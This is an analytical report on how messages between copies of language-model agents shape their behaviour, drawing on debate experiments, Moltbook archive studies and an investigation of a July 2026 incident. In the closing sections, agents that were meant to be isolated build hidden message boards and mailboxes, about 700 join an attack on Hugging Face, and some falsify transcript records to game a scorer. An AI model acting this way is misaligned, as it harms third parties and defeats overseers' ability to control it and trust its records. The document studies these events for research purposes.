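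*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how agents revised their confidence in a claim after reading a peer's confidence. It tested eight models in 73,080 short exchanges, some with no peer message. In Llama 3.1 8B, 41.4% of revised figures fell outside the range between the agent's earlier figure and its peer's. But only 3.7% fell outside it in the direction opposite to the one in which the model's confidence usually drifted without a peer message. Most of the apparent overreaction to the peer could therefore have been drift.

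Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. With Qwen2.5-3B, the final average confidence was 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged. Even wording differences too small to detect in one exchange could change the final average substantially. The simulations assume that agents respond in long discussions as they did in single exchanges. In real groups of 12 agents, the measured responses predicted the next round better than a standard model in which agents average their opinions.

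For the two smallest Qwen models, simulated populations ended with nearly the same average confidence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. Two populations of the same model would come to agree without any contact between them, because their weights are identical.

### What a separate sender adds

A copy may read a message and still give the answer it would have given without it. In the game with two framings, a copy that sees the friendly framing cooperates with probability 0.9 when it decides for itself. A message from A to cooperate raises B's probability only to 0.925, while a message to defect lowers it to 0.675. Because A cooperates nine times as often as it defects, the average effect on B's cooperation is 0.9 × 0.025 − 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.

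Messages from A change B's choice in 4.5% of runs. The effect appears in how often the two agree, which is 86.5% of the time with the message and 82% without it, but not in how often B cooperates overall. For copies, it is therefore better to measure movement towards the sender's answer than the average output.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested directly whether a separate sender is needed. They studied latent messages, in which the sender passes on numbers from its internal computation instead of text. The receiver answered questions with no message, with the sender's message about a different question, with a message it had generated itself using the same amount of computation, or with the sender's real message. The differences in accuracy then divide exactly:

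real − none = (other question − none) + (real − other question)

real − other question = (self-generated − other question) + (real − self-generated)

The last term, real − self-generated, is what the separate sender adds. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 |
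|---|---|---|---|
| Real − none | −1.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Other question − none | −6.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Real − other question | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Real − self-generated | −2.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

On GSM8K, the real message seemed to make little difference to Qwen3-4B's accuracy because two effects nearly cancelled. A message about the wrong question lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and content about the right question raised it again by 5. The receiver did at least as well with its own message as with the sender's, so there was no sign that a separate sender helped.

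On MATH-500, the sender's message beat Qwen3-8B's own by 10.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 20.0). But the same figures imply that Qwen3-8B's own message was about 8 points worse than a message about a different question, which is hard to explain. The test used only 40 questions and ran each once, so some of the gap may be noise. None of the intervals was narrow enough to show that a sender adds nothing. Even if the average effect were zero, messages could still help on some questions and hurt on others.

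If the sender and receiver have identical weights, the sender can contribute only what is in its context and another random sample from the model. An experimenter could distinguish these two contributions by giving the receiver the sender's context and having it write the message itself. If this message worked as well as the sender's, the benefit would come from the information in the context, and the operator could provide that information directly without running a second copy.

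### Tracing a message inside the receiver

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of messages into the receiving model. Three copies of one model first answered a question separately, then read each other's responses and answered again over several rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own response for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. The questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and the models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

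The researchers interrupted some copies just after they had read the others' responses and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among cases in which the copy changed its answer when left to finish, Qwen already gave the new answer when interrupted in 65.4% of cases in debate and 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The reasoning a copy writes after reading a message is therefore weak evidence of what changed its answer.

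To measure influence more finely, Batra and colleagues used the margin log p(Y) − log p(X), where X is the copy's previous answer and Y is the other copy's answer. In Qwen, reading only the other copies' answers raised this margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. Reading only their reasoning raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. Presenting another copy's text as the receiver's own raised the odds of the answer in that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. In Zhu's experiment, changing the sender's label had almost no effect on violations, but the message never appeared to be the executor's own.

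The internal experiments concern attention, the step in which a model's computation for one token draws on earlier tokens. The researchers blocked attention from all later positions to the messages that disagreed with the receiver. They then calculated

share removed = (margin with the message − margin with attention blocked) / (margin with the message − margin with filler text)

A share of 100% means that blocking attention has the same effect as replacing the message with filler. The share was 132% in Llama (95% confidence interval 122 to 144) and 117% in Gemma (111 to 123), which the researchers interpret as attention carrying all of the message's influence. In Qwen, it was 80% (75 to 84). Three quarters of Qwen's layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text, which probably carried the rest.

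In all three models, blocking attention only at the position where the model chooses its answer removed no more than about 30% of the message's influence. Most of that influence passed through the text between the message and the answer.

Batra and colleagues also transferred internal states between two runs of the same weights. The prompts differed only in whether they described another agent as having a strong or a poor track record. The researchers replaced the states at the words of this description in the poor-record run with those from the strong-record run, at one layer. At layer 12 of 32, this replacement recovered 24% of the difference between the runs in Qwen but only 3% in Llama. By that layer, Llama had already copied nearly all of the information to later positions, so replacing the states at the description had little effect.

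Comparing outputs is enough to estimate how much a message changed an answer. Tracing also shows the message's route through the model, and it can show whether a copy uses the information in its internal states. A simple classifier could usually detect from Qwen's states whether the prompt had described the other agent as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, but changing that description moved the margin by only 0.08, while changing the track record moved it by 0.56. Tracing does not remove the overlap with common causes, because a message can pass through a copy's attention and affect its answer even if the copy would have given the same answer without it.

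*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* changed Qwen's internal states and regenerated the play. It found the direction in which those states differed after cooperative and self-interested messages, and removed the component along that direction whenever a copy chose an action. Removing it at layer 22 raised switching in the prisoner's dilemma from 6% to 70%. This shows that play depended on the component, but the paper did not test whether removing a random component would have had a similar effect.

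Over many rounds of debate, the influence of individual messages left the copies with very little independence. Batra and colleagues calculated the effective number of independent voters using the standard formula for effective sample size, which for three copies is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation in whether they are right. After 12 rounds, this number was between 1.02 and 1.07 in debate (ρ from 0.90 to 0.97) and between 1.70 and 2.10 in reflection (ρ from 0.21 to 0.38). These figures cover only questions on which the copies disagreed at first, which leaves out many questions that mislead every copy in the same way. The gap between debate and reflection would probably be smaller across all questions.

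Three rounds of debate made all three copies agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. Debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers for Qwen and Gemma, but not clearly more accurate for Llama. Groups that began split two to one and ended in agreement chose the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

### Messages never sent and slow effects

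Experiments that start from a finished message do not explain why the sender wrote it. In Zhu's follow-up, advice to act directly raised violations by 90 percentage points compared with neutral text, and advice to check first lowered them by 5.5. Coordinators advised acting directly in 23% of cases and checking first in 74%, so the average effect was 0.23 × 90 − 0.74 × 5.5 ≈ 16.5 points. If a different prompt had halved the share of coordinators that advised acting directly, and the rest had advised checking first, the average would have fallen to about 6 points, even though the executor would have responded to each message in the same way.

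A sender's silence can also affect the receiver. Suppose A warns B only when it finds a fault, and B's instructions mention this. If an experimenter hides a warning, B may take the silence to mean that A found nothing wrong. The experimenter would then be measuring the effect of false reassurance instead of the effect of missing information. If the experimenter examines only cases in which A sent a warning, the results also omit the faults that A missed. To include A's decision to send a message in the experiment, the experimenter has to intervene earlier by changing what A observes or does, then let A decide whether to send anything.

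Delayed effects are harder to measure. Zhu scored only the executor's next action. A message that leaves this action unchanged might still enter shared memory and alter a decision days later, or B might repeat it in a file that a third copy reads. Regenerating a longer period can reveal such effects, but random differences between runs also accumulate, so the experimenter needs many more runs. Hiding a message also doesn't undo the sender's changes to shared files, which may contain the same information.

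## Records of deployed agents

Agents that run outside experiments also leave logs, some of them public. The largest come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Agents post in communities organized by topic, called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts up or down. Nobody switched channels on and off or assigned prompts at random, so an analyst must separate influence from common causes using the records alone.

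### What the Moltbook archive records

The Moltbook Observatory Archive is a public dataset that software collects from Moltbook without intervening in it. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that covers the 100 days from 27 January to 6 May 2026 and contains 3,105,136 posts, 1,691,560 comments, 179,062 agents and 8,683 communities. Each post has an author ID, community, time and score, and about 80% of agents have a public description of themselves.

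The archive omits the agents' system prompts. Li, Han and colleagues note that the agents run on various models, but they list no field that identifies each agent's model or shows whether a person wrote or approved a post. An analyst therefore can't pick out the copies of one model from the listed fields alone. The archive also shows what agents wrote but not everything they read. A comment suggests that the agent saw the post it answered, but the archive has no record of agents reading posts they didn't answer.

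*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines ten public datasets from the platform's first month. It includes descriptions for 38.7% of 148,335 agents and what appear to be the owners' X accounts for 35.3%. Knowing the owners would help identify common causes, because one person may give several agents similar prompts. The data also include 3.16 million comments from about a month, nearly twice as many as the archive has for 100 days. Unless some of these are duplicates, the archive is missing many comments, which are the clearest record of contact between agents.

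Researchers also disagree about whether the agents have memory. Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents do not appear to have it, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents. If the agents do have private memory, the archive also lacks that part of their context.

In Feng and colleagues' data, 57.2% of all posts were commands in a fixed format for mbc-20, a token-trading scheme on the platform. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. The agents may have copied the format from each other, or owners may have given many agents the same script, and the posts would look the same in either case.

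### Communities that became more distinct

Li, Han and colleagues analysed communities with at least 50 agents, 500 posts, 8 active weeks and an average of half a comment per post. They excluded the general community, which covers every topic. This left 42 communities with 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of two posts by the cosine of the angle between their lists. For each community, they averaged this similarity over pairs of posts from the same week and fitted a straight line to the weekly averages over 18 weeks.

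Similarity among posts within a community rose in 23 communities and fell in 19. The rise was statistically significant in 12 and the fall in 8. On average, similarity within a community rose by 0.004 per week, while similarity among posts drawn at random from all 42 communities fell by 0.003 per week. On average, therefore, the communities became more uniform relative to the platform.

One community, usdc, which shares its name with a digital currency, also raised the average considerably, with a slope of 0.045. Without it, the average slope would be 0.0026. Half of the 42 communities had slopes below 0.002.

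The communities' vocabularies also diverged. The average divergence across all pairs of communities rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a measure that is zero when two communities use each word at the same rate. Divergence increased in 816 of the 861 pairs.

### Separating sorting from influence

Sorting, a form of the homophily described earlier, can make a community more uniform without any member changing. Suppose a community has 50 agents that write formally and 50 that write informally. Two randomly chosen members share a style about half the time. If 30 informal agents leave and 30 formal ones join, two members share a style about 68% of the time.

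In a stable-cohort test, which holds membership roughly constant, Li, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis using only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. Most of the 31 communities with enough such agents had slopes that were negative or close to zero. No community that had become more uniform overall showed a significant rise among these long-standing members. If members had slowly adapted to each other, this group would have had the most time to do so.

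The arrival test covers agents whose first post came after week 4. Across 21,849 pairings of a newcomer with a community, the newcomer's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to that community's average post and 0.34 to the average post of another community chosen at random. The first figure was higher than the second in 41 of the 42 communities.

Newcomers that fitted in also seemed to stay longer. Among 12,140 agents with at least three posts, those whose posts were closer than the median to their community's average stayed about two days longer than the rest (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40) and posted more often (8.1 times a week compared with 6.8). The researchers conclude that communities developed their own language mainly by attracting and keeping agents that already fitted, but they call their analysis mostly correlational.

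### What the tests leave confounded

The arrival test would be more convincing for people, who usually need time to pick up a community's habits, than for language models, which can adapt to text in their context immediately. If an agent reads ten posts in a community before writing its first, that first post may already reflect their influence. The gap of 0.13 could therefore come from sorting, immediate influence, or both.

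Arrival similarity may also reflect topic alone, since posts about security resemble each other. The researchers found that agents' public descriptions accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in arrival similarity. But a description is a poor substitute for the system prompt, because an agent with a vague description may still have a prompt that tells it to discuss security. Feng and colleagues compared agents' descriptions with their posts and found that only 5.83% of posts exceeded a similarity threshold, barely more than the 5% expected from random pairings.

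A better test would follow the same agent across communities. If its tone and wording changed between communities within the same week, while its topic stayed similar, that would suggest the immediate context was the cause. If it wrote the same way everywhere, sorting would be the better explanation. The test could include only a minority of agents, because 85.6% of those in Feng and colleagues' data were active in a single community.

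The stable-cohort test is better at ruling out slow convergence, but it selects agents by how long they stayed. If agents that fit in stay longer, those in the cohort may have been similar from the start, with little room to converge. Agents that stayed only briefly could have adapted more. The test also measures change in similarity over time, so an influence that acted fully in the first week and then stayed constant would give a slope of zero, as would one that moved every member in the same direction.

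The retention result has different problems. The researchers compared each post with the average of all other posts in its community that week, including others by the same agent, so an agent that posted often pulled the average towards itself and looked more typical. If they also scored agents on posts from their whole stay, agents that adapted over time would look more typical the longer they stayed, so influence could produce the same association. Scoring only each agent's first post, against an average that excluded the agent's other posts, would avoid both problems.

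Communities with a larger share of agents that arrived in the second half of the period became uniform more slowly, which is evidence against the idea that newcomers drove the convergence. The usdc community had the steepest rise in similarity, yet only 2% of its agents arrived in that half. Its agents wrote an average of two posts each, so few can have adapted over many weeks. The rise may be due to departures, or agents may have had fewer different things to post about. When the researchers split communities into narrower topics, similarity rose in 103 of 170 topics, but significantly in only 27.

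Changes to the underlying models are another possible common cause. Li, Han and colleagues allowed for them by subtracting the platform's weekly average from every post, and similarity still rose in 32 communities. Subtracting the average removes the effect of a change that affects all agents equally, but not the effect of an update to one model whose agents are concentrated in a few communities. Nobody can check for such an update without a record of which model each agent used.

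### Short-lived effects

Other studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about influence. Li, Li and Zhou studied roughly the first three weeks and found that agents ignored feedback from the community and barely reacted to those they interacted with, and that no agent kept a leading position for long. The average meaning of a day's posts quickly became almost constant, although individual posts remained very different. The constant average is weak evidence about influence, because tens of thousands of posts a day from a stable mix of prompts would have nearly the same average whether or not agents affected each other. The finding that agents barely reacted to those they interacted with is more direct evidence.

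Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that conflict early in a thread made conflict later in the thread more likely. They also report that agents, especially those with many upvotes, posted more after their most popular post. But the timing of the most popular post isn't random. Activity on the platform peaked early, so early posts may have attracted the most votes. An agent that posted at a steady rate would then have made most of its posts after its most popular one.

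Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used software to label the archive's posts and comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Of the replies to negative text, 29.67% were negative, compared with 19.61% of all comments. Most replies to negative text (53.36%) were neutral.

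These results concern very different periods:

| Study | What it compares | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | Replies to negative text and all comments | One reply | More negative replies |
| Feng and colleagues | Threads with and without early conflict | One thread | More later conflict |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | Posts and the next day's comments | One day | Little sign of delayed spread |
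| Li, Li and Zhou | Agents' posts and the feedback and contact they had | Up to about three weeks | Little reaction |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Long-standing members over time | 18 weeks | No general convergence |

The findings are all consistent with text affecting an agent only while it is in the agent's context. A hostile comment would change an agent's reply to it, but an agent without memory would write its next post elsewhere as if it had never read the comment.

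Even within a thread, such an effect would fade quickly. The published totals imply that about 17% of replies to non-negative text were negative. If each reply responds only to the text directly above it, a negative comment makes the next reply about 13 percentage points more likely to be negative, the second 1.7 points (0.13 × 0.13), and the third only 0.2 points. Long chains were also rare, since just 13% of comments came after the first reply.

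The same results are also consistent with no influence on tone. A post about a scam is likely to be negative, and so are comments about the scam, however the post describes it. Agents with combative prompts may seek out heated threads. An operator could separate these explanations by rewording the parent comment in a neutral tone and regenerating the agent's reply, but the archive lacks the prompts needed to do this. Comparing correlations across days doesn't settle the question either. Ben Chaabane and colleagues found almost the same correlation between posts and comments on the same day as between posts and the next day's comments, which a slowly changing set of topics would produce.

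The reactions to mbc-20 are clearer evidence of influence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities unrelated to trading, and 305 of those posts complained about it. Similar weights and prompts might make agents equally irritable, but an agent has to learn of a particular scheme before it can complain about it. Complaints appeared even in 30 communities that had received no mbc-20 posts. The agents could have learned of the scheme from other agents' posts or from an owner.

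Among agents active for at least seven days, the average similarity between an agent's description and everything it had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. This suggests a lasting change, and contact with others may have drawn agents away from their stated interests. But agents also commented more as they became more active, and a comment has to address someone else's topic. Analyzing posts and comments separately would show whether the agents changed or only wrote a larger share of comments.

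An effect can also last in a community without lasting in any agent, because a post stays on the platform after its author's session ends and each agent that reads it may respond in the same way. Copies that keep reading the same messages can therefore act together for days, even if each would stop soon after the messages disappeared.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, many copies of one model acted together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Both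 organisations published it.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Most pairs of attackers therefore had both identical weights and a way to communicate.

The investigation did not compare agents that had read the messages with agents that had not. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so the investigators could not say how often agents without access to the board tried something similar. Such a comparison would have to account for task difficulty, because agents usually found the board after receiving an impossible task, and agents that never found it would more often have had tasks they could solve. The best comparison would be between copies given the same impossible task, some of which finished before the board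 existed.

The timing still gives some evidence of influence. On 11 July, after one agent posted a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI had launched these agents in several batches over five days. If identical weights had led each copy to the same idea after a certain amount of work, copies from different batches would have joined the attack at different times. Instead, hundreds joined within hours. Some also reproduced a specific finding that another agent had posted.

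Common causes also contributed. According to OpenAI, an earlier board disappeared on 6 July when the company replaced the system that held it. By 8 July, newly launched agents had created two more, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The tendency to create a board therefore did not depend on messages from earlier agents. Similarly, one agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, and another apparently thought of the same thing independently about five hours later. Other agents then began using mailboxes, and the reasoning of at least one shows that it copied the idea from the board.

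An agent explaining why others acted as it did can mistake its own influence for a coincidence between similar agents. The agent that started the main board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but METR's reconstruction indicates that that agent's messages had inspired them.

The investigators also had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited an interest in learning how the test was scored, and 25 cited a direct assignment from another agent. The interest in scoring came largely from the shared task, and the agents learned from the board where to pursue it. If most of them needed both the interest and the board's information to join, the number who joined can't be divided between common causes and messages, just as the joint effect of code and message can't be divided in the library example.

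METR's results differ from those on Moltbook partly because the agents ran under different conditions. The agents in the incident had nearly the same goal, ran for up to several days and kept returning to one board. On Moltbook, nearly two thirds of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments.

### Missing and falsified records

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check how complete these were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and identified the likely author of six more. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen for signs of the attack, contained about 30% of the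 activity related to it. Because that set was selected by what the agents did, it could also have made them look more alike than they were.

Some of the losses changed what agents knew. When the software reset an agent's working environment, it also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember. In a log that begins after such a reset, these messages would seem to come from another agent.

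Timing was also uncertain because the transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated times from nearby clues and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. The estimates are precise enough to show a change over several hours, but they may not show which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

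At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified results. Agents altered these records because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. The investigators found such cases only in small tests, but could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

In the cases of falsified transcript entries that METR describes, the agent also received the false result. The transcript therefore still shows what was in the agent's context, and an operator could replay its next output correctly. But the transcript may show one action when the computer carried out another. The operator then can't reliably analyze influence through a shared environment, because that requires knowing which agent changed what.

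A small share of bad records can introduce an error larger than the effect being measured. In the game with two framings, the copies agreed in 86.5% of runs, which gave a correlation of 0.73. Suppose the records for 7% of runs might be wrong about whether the copies agreed. The true agreement could then be anywhere from 79.5% to 93.5%, and the correlation anywhere from 0.59 to 0.87. This range is about three times as wide as the 0.09 of the correlation that depended on the message alone. In the incident, 7% of transcripts had at least one falsified entry, so the share of false entries is much smaller, but an analyst who doesn't know which entries are false can't assume they are unimportant.

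The false entries were also not spread at random. Agents used the board to share ways of falsifying records, so those that read more messages were probably more likely to have false records. Comparing frequent and occasional readers would then mix the effect of messages on behaviour with their effect on the log. The names on messages were not fully reliable either. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, they had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total.

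The investigators relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that the instances often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the same weights may have shaped both the behaviour and the description of it. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

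The investigators could have answered some of the open questions with replays, for example by giving a copy its recorded context without the messages from the board. But OpenAI deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it after the incident, and the investigators could not run it. They had only the logs for about 95% of the attackers.
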